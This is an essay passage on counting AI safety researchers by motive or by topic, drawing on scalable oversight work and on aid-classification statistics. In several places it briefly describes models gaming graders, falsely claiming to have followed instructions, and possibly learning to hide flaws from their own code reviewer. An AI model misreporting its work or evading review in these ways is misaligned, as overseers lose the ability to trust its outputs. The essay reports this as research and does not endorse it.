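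Goodfire is the hardest to classify because its public statements support several readings. McGrath writes that the company isn't trying to build general superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment methods because others seem to be racing towards it. The same essay describes scientific discovery as a core part of the mission, and a researcher could work on Alzheimer's disease there without thinking about catastrophe. An anonymous staff survey could reveal individual motives. The best evidence of the company's aim would be a decision that cost it money, such as refusing a profitable contract because the work would make models harder to check.

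Whether Goodfire's research passes the counterfactual test depends on the company's customers and investors. If most of its income comes from biology and debugging, much of the research would probably exist without any fear of catastrophe, and so would fail. More of it would pass if customers mainly want protection from AI that escapes control. Even then, a customer that buys this protection to avoid lawsuits might not fear catastrophe, so the result would depend on what the customer was trying to prevent.

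Papers with authors from several groups can't be sorted this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from AI companies, non-profits and universities, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT. A content count can include the paper once, but an intent count would require asking each author, and coauthors might give different answers.

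## Scalable oversight research done for commercial reasons

A company that trains an AI system has to tell good outputs from bad ones, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. When people can't reliably do this without help, the company might fund scalable oversight research just to improve its products.

### Why bad ratings make bad products

In RLHF, the reward model learns from raters' choices. Suppose raters compare a correct piece of code with one that has a hidden flaw. The gap between the scores that the reward model learns to give them is

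score of correct code − score of flawed code = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who choose the correct code and ln is the natural logarithm. If 90% choose it, the gap is 2.2. If the flaw is subtle and only 60% do, the gap shrinks to 0.4, so training favours correct code only weakly. If the flawed code looks neater and 60% prefer it, the gap is −0.4 and training makes the model worse. Paying for more ratings wouldn't help, because most of the extra raters would make the same mistake.

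OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. The same problem affects training data that models write. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo expects oversight methods to become important for producing such data, as people find it harder to label AI outputs correctly.

Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests. But a program can't confirm that a market report is good, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this kind of checking works only when there is a verifiable answer.

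### Critics, step-by-step feedback and debate

An AI critic reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts that look wrong and explains the problem. A person then checks the criticisms and rates the answer. In one example from OpenAI, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's path began with those characters. The critic pointed out that somebody could get around this check by using a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2". Many raters would miss the flaw but could confirm it after reading the explanation.

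Feedback on each step of a solution catches correct answers reached by bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A teacher who marks only the answer gives full marks, and the pupil then wrongly simplifies 16/65 to 1/5. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call reasoning like this "spurious reasoning". To prevent it, a developer has people or a model rate each step of many solutions, trains a reward model on those ratings, and uses the reward model to score the steps of new solutions. Scoring each step also helps with long tasks, because training can correct the step that went wrong without penalising the others.

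In debate, one model gives an answer and another, often a copy of the first, attacks the answer. The first model responds, and they continue for several rounds. A judge then picks the winner, and training rewards that side. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that a judge who can't assess the answer directly may still be able to tell whether it survived the challenges. The method fails if the more persuasive debater wins regardless of the truth.

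### The critics experiment

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested LLM critics on the kind of work OpenAI was paying people to rate. The lead author is Nat McAleese, not the Stephen McAleese who counted AI safety researchers. The paper came from the scalable oversight team in OpenAI's "superalignment" group, which studied how to control AI smarter than people.

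To train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, the team needed code with known mistakes. Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. The team asked them to use bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked three machine-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

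The team also used a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises six. If each criticised passage earns a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.3 to 2.0, but if the bonus is 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.2 to 2.9. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also include more invented ones.

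For comparison, contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human critics did. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it.

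The results for naturally occurring errors are less clear. The paper's abstract reports that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's announcement says they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, their reviews were more thorough than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

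The most commercially interesting result was that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in existing training data. The team ran it, without the search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% as poorly.

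The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" data was bad. If CriticGPT flagged one answer in ten, the flagged answers with serious problems would make up 2.4% of the total. The difference between 24% and 6% may have arisen because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, helped reviewers notice mistakes, or persuaded some of them that an invented problem was real.

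McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better ratings led to a better model, because separate training runs would have cost too much. They also warned that critics could introduce new biases into the ratings. Even so, any developer would want to know about hundreds of errors in its best training data, and OpenAI announced it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process.

### A code reviewer for customers

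Maja Trębacz, who worked on the critics experiment, later helped develop an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

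They designed it to comment only when a comment is likely to be worth the reader's time:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 70% chance of being right then saves 32.5 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance wastes 12.5. The reviewer should therefore not report unlikely bugs. Someone worried that a model had deliberately planted a flaw might still want to see the comment with a 10% chance of being right, because missing the flaw could do far more harm than losing an hour.

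OpenAI uses different checks when it trains models to write code. These are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, since false alarms matter less when no customer has to read them. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presents the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice", and the training checks seem to fit that description at least as well.

The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it could learn to get flaws past its own checks. To look for signs of this, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often people changed code after the reviewer commented on it. People made changes after 46% of comments on code written by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by humans, which the team took as evidence that the reviewer remained similarly effective. But this comparison can't detect a successfully hidden flaw, because the reviewer wouldn't comment on it. The team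 acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure the problem directly.

### AI graders in ordinary training

Many developers now use AI models as graders, often with a rubric, a list of criteria like a teacher's mark scheme. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, a judge model gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, its weighted average is

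(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) spent only about $12 on grading for 50 training steps. The average score on the training questions rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then began to fall.

Large developers use the same approach. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model, describes how the model ranks its own answers against rubrics, some of which are meant to stop it from exploiting the grading. Moonshot AI keeps the model's judgement accurate by also training it on tasks with checkable answers. The company's page on the model adds that an AI judge selects the best simulated tasks as training data.

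DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check automatically, it replaced conventional reward models with one model trained both to write answers and to grade them. This method needed only a small set of human ratings.

Customers can also buy oversight. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how a customer writes a rubric for an AI agent's work. A separate grader checks the result without seeing how the agent produced it, and returns comments so the agent can try again. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) write in *Outcomes* that this is needed because agents are "good at producing things that look done". For example, a research brief might have tidy footnotes but misquote its sources. Safety researchers worry about much the same problem, though usually with higher stakes.

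AI graders and rubrics are therefore a normal part of building models, at least at several large developers, though companies seldom reveal how much of their training relies on them. Step-by-step feedback is also an active area of research. *EnGRICH* (2026), for instance, uses human critiques to train graders whose individual criticisms are sound, so that a grader doesn't get full credit for reaching the right verdict for bad reasons.

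There is much less evidence that companies train products by debate. Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) describes a feature in which GPT drafts a response and Claude reviews it. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* describes another in which a third model compares two models' reports. Both features help people judge AI output, but the models don't answer each other's objections as debaters would.

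### How much of model training counts

This is a problem for the content criterion, because if producing reliable reward signals is oversight research, much of model training qualifies. Suppose a company has 400 people who train models after the initial text-prediction stage. Twenty study how to supervise AI on tasks that nobody can judge, 80 build graders and rubrics, and 300 write questions, collect ratings and run the training. The company has 20, 100 or 400 oversight researchers, depending on the definition. For comparison, Stephen McAleese's total for technical researchers in the whole field was 604.

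ETO's rule against counting general improvements in accuracy doesn't settle whether to count this research, because a better grader improves accuracy by improving oversight. A narrower definition of oversight might work better, and at least three are plausible.

One option is to count only work on tasks beyond human judgement. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's description of scalable oversight as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. It would exclude many rubrics, since developers often call a task "hard to verify" when a program can't check it but a person can. For example, most wedding guests can tell whether a speech is funny, but a developer uses an AI grader for speeches because people are slow and expensive.

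But this limit would also exclude much of the critics experiment. Researchers can measure whether a critic works only if somebody knows the right answer, so they test it on mistakes that people have inserted or already found. Judging the method by its intended tasks would allow the experiment to count, but would also reintroduce the researchers' aims, which the content criterion is supposed to ignore.

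Work with little connection to safety also falls within the limit. For example, nobody can reliably predict which of 10,000 adverts will sell the most shoes, so a company that uses sales figures to train a grader for adverts is supervising AI beyond human judgement. But this does little to help anyone control a dangerous system.

Whether a task is beyond human judgement also depends on the budget for human review. McAleese and colleagues thought their contractors did worse than the critics mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked specialised knowledge. An expert with a whole day might have caught many of the bugs the contractors missed.

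Another possibility is to count only work on models that may mislead their overseers, which seems closer to the fear of losing control. This would still include commercial work, because ordinary training often produces models that fool their graders. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls for rubrics that a model can't satisfy through keyword stuffing or excessive length. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses similar tricks by adding criteria for what each part of an answer should not do. *Kimi K2* describes a "hack-check layer" that catches false claims to have followed instructions. A model that writes an 80-word caption and says it has 50 words has misled its overseer, and fixing this also makes the company's model better at writing captions.

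This limit wrongly excludes oversight of unintentional mistakes. Suppose a model designs a flood barrier using calculations that no engineer can follow. A method for finding errors in the design could save thousands of lives even if the model never tries to mislead anyone. Counting only research on deliberate deception would exclude the caption but not solve the problem of the barrier. It would also require knowing a model's motives instead of a researcher's, which is difficult too.

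The definition could instead require evaluation on worst cases, which Ngo considers a mark of safety research. But *Defining alignment research* places scalable oversight one step short of the worst case, and the critics experiment used deliberately difficult bugs but mostly reported average results. Most methods have to work in ordinary cases before there is much reason to attack them, so a strict rule would leave out the early research that later work depends on. The rule would also admit a shop that, mainly to protect its sales, tests its review filter by paying people to write the most convincing fake product reviews they can.

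Applying the three limits to real projects gives quite different answers:

| Work | Tasks beyond human judgement | Models that may mislead | Worst-case evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics experiment | Partly: beyond many contractors in the time available | No | Partly: hard bugs, but average results |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Partly: more code than people can check | Yes, among other aims | No |
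| Kimi K2's check for false claims | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4's grader | Not necessarily | Not its stated purpose | Unclear |

Nothing in the table clearly meets all three limits, but everything except DeepSeek-V4's grader meets at least one, fully or partly. A count by content could therefore include most of a company's work on graders or almost none of it, depending on how strict the count is.

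Interpretability has the same problem to a lesser degree. A company can train and sell a model without understanding its internals, but it can't use reinforcement learning without some way to score the outputs. The counterfactual test therefore excludes more oversight work than interpretability work. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would need reliable graders even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI. The test is more likely to include research with no obvious product, such as whether debate still works when both models are trying to deceive the judge. The critics experiment is harder to classify. A safety team ran it, but companies soon had strong business reasons to build similar tools, so concern about catastrophe may only have made it happen earlier.

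## Choosing a criterion and reporting both counts

Suppose somebody has found out why 1,000 people in AI do their jobs and what they work on. Of these people, 400 want to prevent a catastrophe and work on safety topics, 150 have the motive but work on something else, 350 work on the topics for other reasons, and 100 have neither the motive nor the topic. Four rules give four totals:

| Rule | Who counts | Total |
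|---|---|---|
| Intent | 400 + 150 | 550 |
| Content | 400 + 350 | 750 |
| Both motive and topic | 400 | 400 |
| Either motive or topic | 400 + 150 + 350 | 900 |

All four totals are correct, though the largest is more than twice the smallest. Which one to use as a single number depends on the decision it will inform.

### What another researcher would add

A funder considering a grant needs to know how much useful work other people are already doing. Their motives hardly matter, since a newcomer can use their results just as easily whether they were driven by curiosity or concern. The content criterion is therefore the better starting point. It includes the 350 people who do relevant work for other reasons and excludes the 150 who are concerned but do no relevant work. By this count, one more person increases the effort by 1/750, or 0.13%, whereas the intent count would give 0.18%.

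This count should also include work that would happen without any fear of catastrophe, although the counterfactual test would exclude it. Suppose carmakers will employ 50 people to study robustness whatever donors do. A donor who ignores them might pay for a 51st, believing that nobody else was working on the problem. For judging the grant itself, it is more useful to ask whether the research would happen without it. If an applicant has a 60% chance of finding other money for the same research, funding her adds only 0.4 of a researcher on average, unless the other funder then supports someone else.

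The best objection, also raised against Leech's model, is that work on a relevant topic may do little to solve the problem. If each of the 350 adds a fifth as much as a motivated researcher, the field has the equivalent of 400 + 0.2 × 350 = 470 people, which is below even the intent count. The critics may well be right about the discount, but a funder can only apply it to people who have been counted. The objection is therefore a reason to weight the content count and publish the weight.

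Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many people the problem needs. A reader of Hilton's estimate of 400 couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the field to grow to 500 or to 500,000. Stephen McAleese later replied that a few thousand full-time equivalents seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources similar problems had needed.

### How much relevant knowledge people produce

Counting by subject matter also suits this question, preferably with papers or results as the unit. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on its author's motive, and the 150 people who are motivated by safety but work on other things produce none of the knowledge in question.

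A topic count measures the volume of papers rather than the knowledge in them. Researchers can double their output by splitting each result into two papers, and readers learn nothing from many papers. Having specialists read a random sample would give a better measure of knowledge. If they found something they could use in 8 papers out of 100, a literature of 2,000 papers would contain about 160 useful ones, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 300. Specialists would disagree about individual papers, as Ngo's argument implies, but their reading would still be better evidence of knowledge than a count of another 1,000 titles.

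### Who would stay if the money ran out

Safety jobs at AI companies pay well, and some people hold them mainly for the money. Predicting who would keep working on the problem if it stopped paying requires knowing people's motives. The intent criterion gives a count of 550 people, including 150 who don't work on safety now but might be willing to start.

However, worried people also need an income, and some people without the worry have secure jobs. A tenured professor who studies interpretability out of curiosity keeps her salary when safety funders leave, while an engineer who fears extinction may have to take a job in advertising. Suppose half of the 400 with the motive and 30% of the 350 without it would stay. Then 200 + 105 = 305 people would remain, about a third of whom lack the motive. A forecast should still start with the intent count, but it should also use information about who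 pays each person. It would also help to separate people whose main reason for the work is preventing catastrophe from those for whom it is one reason among several, since the second group has more reasons to leave.

### How fast the field is growing

Either criterion can measure growth if it is used at both dates. Suppose the number of people who work on safety topics but aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe doubles from 350 to 700. The content count, which includes everyone working on those topics, rises from 750 to 1,100, or by 47%, while the count of people trying to prevent a catastrophe (the intent count) stays at 550. Both results are correct, and a reader might want either. But someone who compared the earlier intent count with the later content count would report that the field had doubled, which is false under both criteria.

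A fixed rule can become outdated, which is a serious objection in a field this young. A 2019 topic list might omit much of today's research on AI control, so a count based on it would understate growth. The solution is to update the rule and apply the new version to the old data as well.

An analysis of British aid shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. For Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, researchers trained a model on the projects that the UK's foreign and development ministry had labelled as climate-related in 2022, then used it to reclassify earlier projects by the same standard. Official figures showed that the ministry's climate finance had grown by 34% since 2016, but under the 2022 standard it had grown by 7%. Most of the apparent growth came from labelling more kinds of project as climate finance.

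### Purpose and content in official statistics

Government statisticians have had to make the same choice about research budgets. Their international guide is the OECD's Frascati Manual. Its chapter *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) distinguishes a research project's purpose from its content. In its example, a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells to power military equipment in remote places. The content is energy-related engineering, but the primary objective is defence.

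The manual recommends classifying budgets by primary objective because these statistics are meant to document government policy. It adds that researchers are the least likely to be able to supply this information, so statisticians should get it from budgets. "Purpose" here means the funder's purpose, so an interpretability grant from a defence ministry would count as defence research even if everyone on the project feared an AI catastrophe.

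Even this system classifies by subject matter when there is no specific purpose to record. Universities receive general government funding that they can spend on research of their choosing. The manual puts this money under "general advancement of knowledge" and then divides it by field, such as medical or engineering sciences. Someone counting safety researchers could treat academics with no stated aim the same way.

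The International Energy Agency's statistics come closer to a content count. They cover all programmes concerned with certain energy technologies, including fuel cells, so on a literal reading they would include the military project. They also cover demonstration projects and state-owned companies, so they differ from the manual's energy category in more than one way. The manual warns readers not to confuse the two series, but it doesn't suggest abolishing either.

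Many projects have several purposes. A government might fund an aircraft mainly for its air force, but also to increase exports and help civil aviation. Under the manual, countries may record all of these objectives but should report only the primary one internationally. The totals then add up, but they leave out every secondary aim.

### Grading mixed purposes

Foreign aid statistics keep some of this detail. Since the late 1990s, donor governments have used "Rio markers" to show whether an aid project pursues environmental goals such as adapting to climate change. The current handbook, the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), defines three grades:

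| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Principal (2) | The goal is fundamental to the project's design or motivation: it "would not have been funded but for that objective" |
| Significant (1) | The project has other main goals, but its designers shaped or adjusted it to help meet this one |
| Not targeted (0) | Someone examined the project and found that it doesn't pursue the goal in any significant way |

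A blank means that nobody has assessed the project, which keeps missing information separate from a real zero.

The grades depend on stated purpose, so relevance and useful side effects aren't enough under the handbook's rules. A programme that prepares hospitals for more insect-borne disease because of climate change can receive the adaptation marker, but one that improves treatment of the same diseases without mentioning climate can't, even if it saves as many lives. The two teams with identical lie detectors differ in the same way. The "principal" grade also contains a counterfactual test, which specifies that the concern in question is the funder's and so avoids one ambiguity in Riedel and Deibel's version.

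### What happened when donors graded themselves

*Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) checked the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation in 2012. It found that 3,444, or 66%, didn't explicitly aim at adaptation. Another 439 had too little information to judge. The remaining projects accounted for $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had reported. One of the doubtful projects was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

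Other studies found similar problems. *Are international climate aid really climate-related?* (Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet, 2023) reports that 48.6% of 63,195 supposedly climate-relevant projects from 2002 to 2018 had nothing to do with climate.

Some of this apparent misreporting may be the reviewers' mistake, because donors could have had documents that outsiders never saw. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) measured how much this matters in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*. They trained a classifier on Weikmans and colleagues' judgements, then applied it to 46,280 projects from five large donors. It classified 75% of the projects as graded too high. On a small set of projects that experts had graded with access to detailed documents, the classifier marked 54% of the donors' grades as too high, while the experts marked only 22%.

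Borst and colleagues used the difference to correct the larger result. Their formula is the same as the one for correcting a count of safety papers, with the experts' judgements as the standard:

corrected rate = 75% × (precision ÷ recall) = 75% × 0.43 ≈ 32%

The small sample leaves a wide range, from 20% to 48%. More than half of the apparent misreporting disappears once graders have better information, but about a third of projects are still graded too high.

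Anyone who judges researchers' motives from abstracts will probably miss unstated aims, as the reviewers did. Companies' own totals may be inflated, as the donors' were. Weikmans and colleagues cite earlier evidence that governments exaggerated more when they were under greater political pressure to act on climate change. AI companies that want to appear careful have a similar incentive to define safety staff broadly.

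The middle grade, "significant", is the hardest to assign correctly. Only about one in nine of the projects that donors had marked "significant" held up when Weikmans and colleagues reviewed them. The classifier also did worst on this grade, scoring 60 out of 100 on a scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 87 for "principal" and 94 for "not targeted".

Most of the growth in climate aid is in this grade too. *Beyond creative accounting* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that aid marked "significant" increased tenfold from 2009 to 2023. Aid marked "principal" rose by 179%, not much more than the 165% rise in aid with no climate goal. Some of the change came from more accurate marking, since officials had previously overlooked projects that deserved a marker. In 2009 they marked only 58% of renewable energy aid as helping to limit climate change,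 compared with 85% in 2023. UNCTAD concludes that the official climate share of aid from individual donor countries, which rose from 6% to 16%, was almost certainly too low at the start and too high at the end.

A count of safety researchers could go wrong in the same way. As more people mention safety in their job titles and grant applications, the number with some safety motive could rise quickly while the number whose main motive is safety barely changes. Publishing a separate count for each grade would at least show where the growth was. The OECD now runs automated and manual checks on the markers and asks donors to revise entries whose titles and descriptions show no clear link to the goal.

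### A procedure for reporting both counts

Whoever makes the count should first write down the question, the unit, the date, whose motive matters and which harms qualify, so that readers can tell whether the estimate suits another purpose.

The next step is to record motive and topic in separate columns. Once someone has merged them into a single "safety researcher" column, nobody can recover one count from the other. Mixed cases need grades, and the Rio scale works for both columns: 2 for a main motive or a central topic, 1 for a contributing motive or a partly relevant topic, and 0 for neither, with a blank for people nobody has assessed. The 1,000 people in the example might look like this:

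| | Central topic | Partly relevant topic | Other topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main motive** | 180 | 70 | 50 | 300 |
| **Contributing motive** | 70 | 80 | 100 | 250 |
| **No such motive** | 150 | 200 | 100 | 450 |
| **Total** | 400 | 350 | 250 | 1,000 |

A strict intent count includes only the 300 people for whom safety is a main motive, and a broad one includes all 550 for whom it is a motive at all. The content count ranges from 400 to 750, and the number of people who qualify on both motive and topic ranges from 180 to 400. Someone who prefers a different rule can add up the relevant cells.

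Giving the middle grade a partial weight turns the grades into a single number, but that number should appear alongside the grades, not replace them. Many aid donors use a partial weight, most commonly counting 40% of the money in "significant" projects. The same weight here would give 300 + 0.4 × 250 = 400 people by intent, but donors' weights have ranged from 0 to 100%, which would give anything from 300 to 550. For topics, a better alternative is to ask people how much of their time they spend on safety.

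Two people should then classify the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. Weikmans and colleagues had the resources for only one round of coding, so they couldn't show how much their results depended on who did the coding. Riedel and Deibel invited safety researchers to help classify papers they had found ambiguous. That can improve a database, but it can't measure agreement across the whole database, because the ambiguous papers are the hardest to classify.

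The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which the two coders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each assign some safety motive to 55% of people, and they agree on 80% of the people they code. If they assigned the motive at random, at the same rate, they would agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Kappa is their agreement above chance (0.295) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.495), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Coders should report kappa separately for motive and topic, since they will probably agree less about motive.

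High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, because both may misread the same vague job description. Asking some of the people why they do their work would provide a check, as the detailed documents did in the aid study. Their answers could then be used to correct the larger count.

A random sample is enough to estimate these counts. Classifying 200 of the 1,000 people would give the broad intent count to within about 60 either way, much less than the gap of 250 between the strict and broad versions. In AI safety, finding the population to sample from is harder than classifying its members.

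The published result should be a range, with uncertainty about the definition kept separate from uncertainty about the data. Hilton's range of 200 to 1,000 combined doubt about judgement calls with gaps in the database, so readers can't tell whether a better search or a different definition would change the answer more. For the example, a good summary would be "300–550 people by motive, 400–750 by topic and 180–400 by both, give or take the sampling error". Another reader asked Hilton for a similar estimate for at least one other cause, which would make the number easier to interpret if both counts followed the same rule.

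Reporting both counts takes more work than producing a single total, and journalists will probably still quote one number. But if a company announced a safety staff of 750, readers could at least check whether it had used the broad content count.

### When AI systems do the research

All of these counts are based on the assumption that people do the work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents researched how a weak model could train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the gain didn't carry over to production.

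A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods also worked on larger models and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied the creation of new benchmarks, found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas. The findings may differ because Chen and colleagues' agents already had benchmarks for checking whether a method worked.

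A headcount misses almost all of the agents' work. The 800 agent-hours in Anthropic's experiment equal 20 working weeks for one person, but add no staff. Two labs with 30 safety researchers each would look identical even if one also ran 10,000 agent-hours of safety research a week. Converting those hours into 250 full-time equivalents would also mislead, because agents do much better on problems that a benchmark can score than on others, so an agent-hour has no fixed value in human time. Estimates should list people and agent-hours (or spending on computation) separately, and divide the agents' work by type. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests tracking experiments, conceptual research and the direct improvement of particular models separately, because they differ in how easily AI can take them over. Under the intent criterion, what matters is the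 aim of the people who set the agents to work. The content criterion can include the agents' output directly, but volume becomes an even weaker sign of progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that errors in this research may be harder to spot than human ones, and that a large body of it may contain hidden correlations, so 100 studies that agree could share one mistake. Headcounts will still be useful for measuring human judgement, which may be what the field runs short of. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, so the number of evaluation designers at a lab may soon be a better measure of its capacity than its total safety staff.
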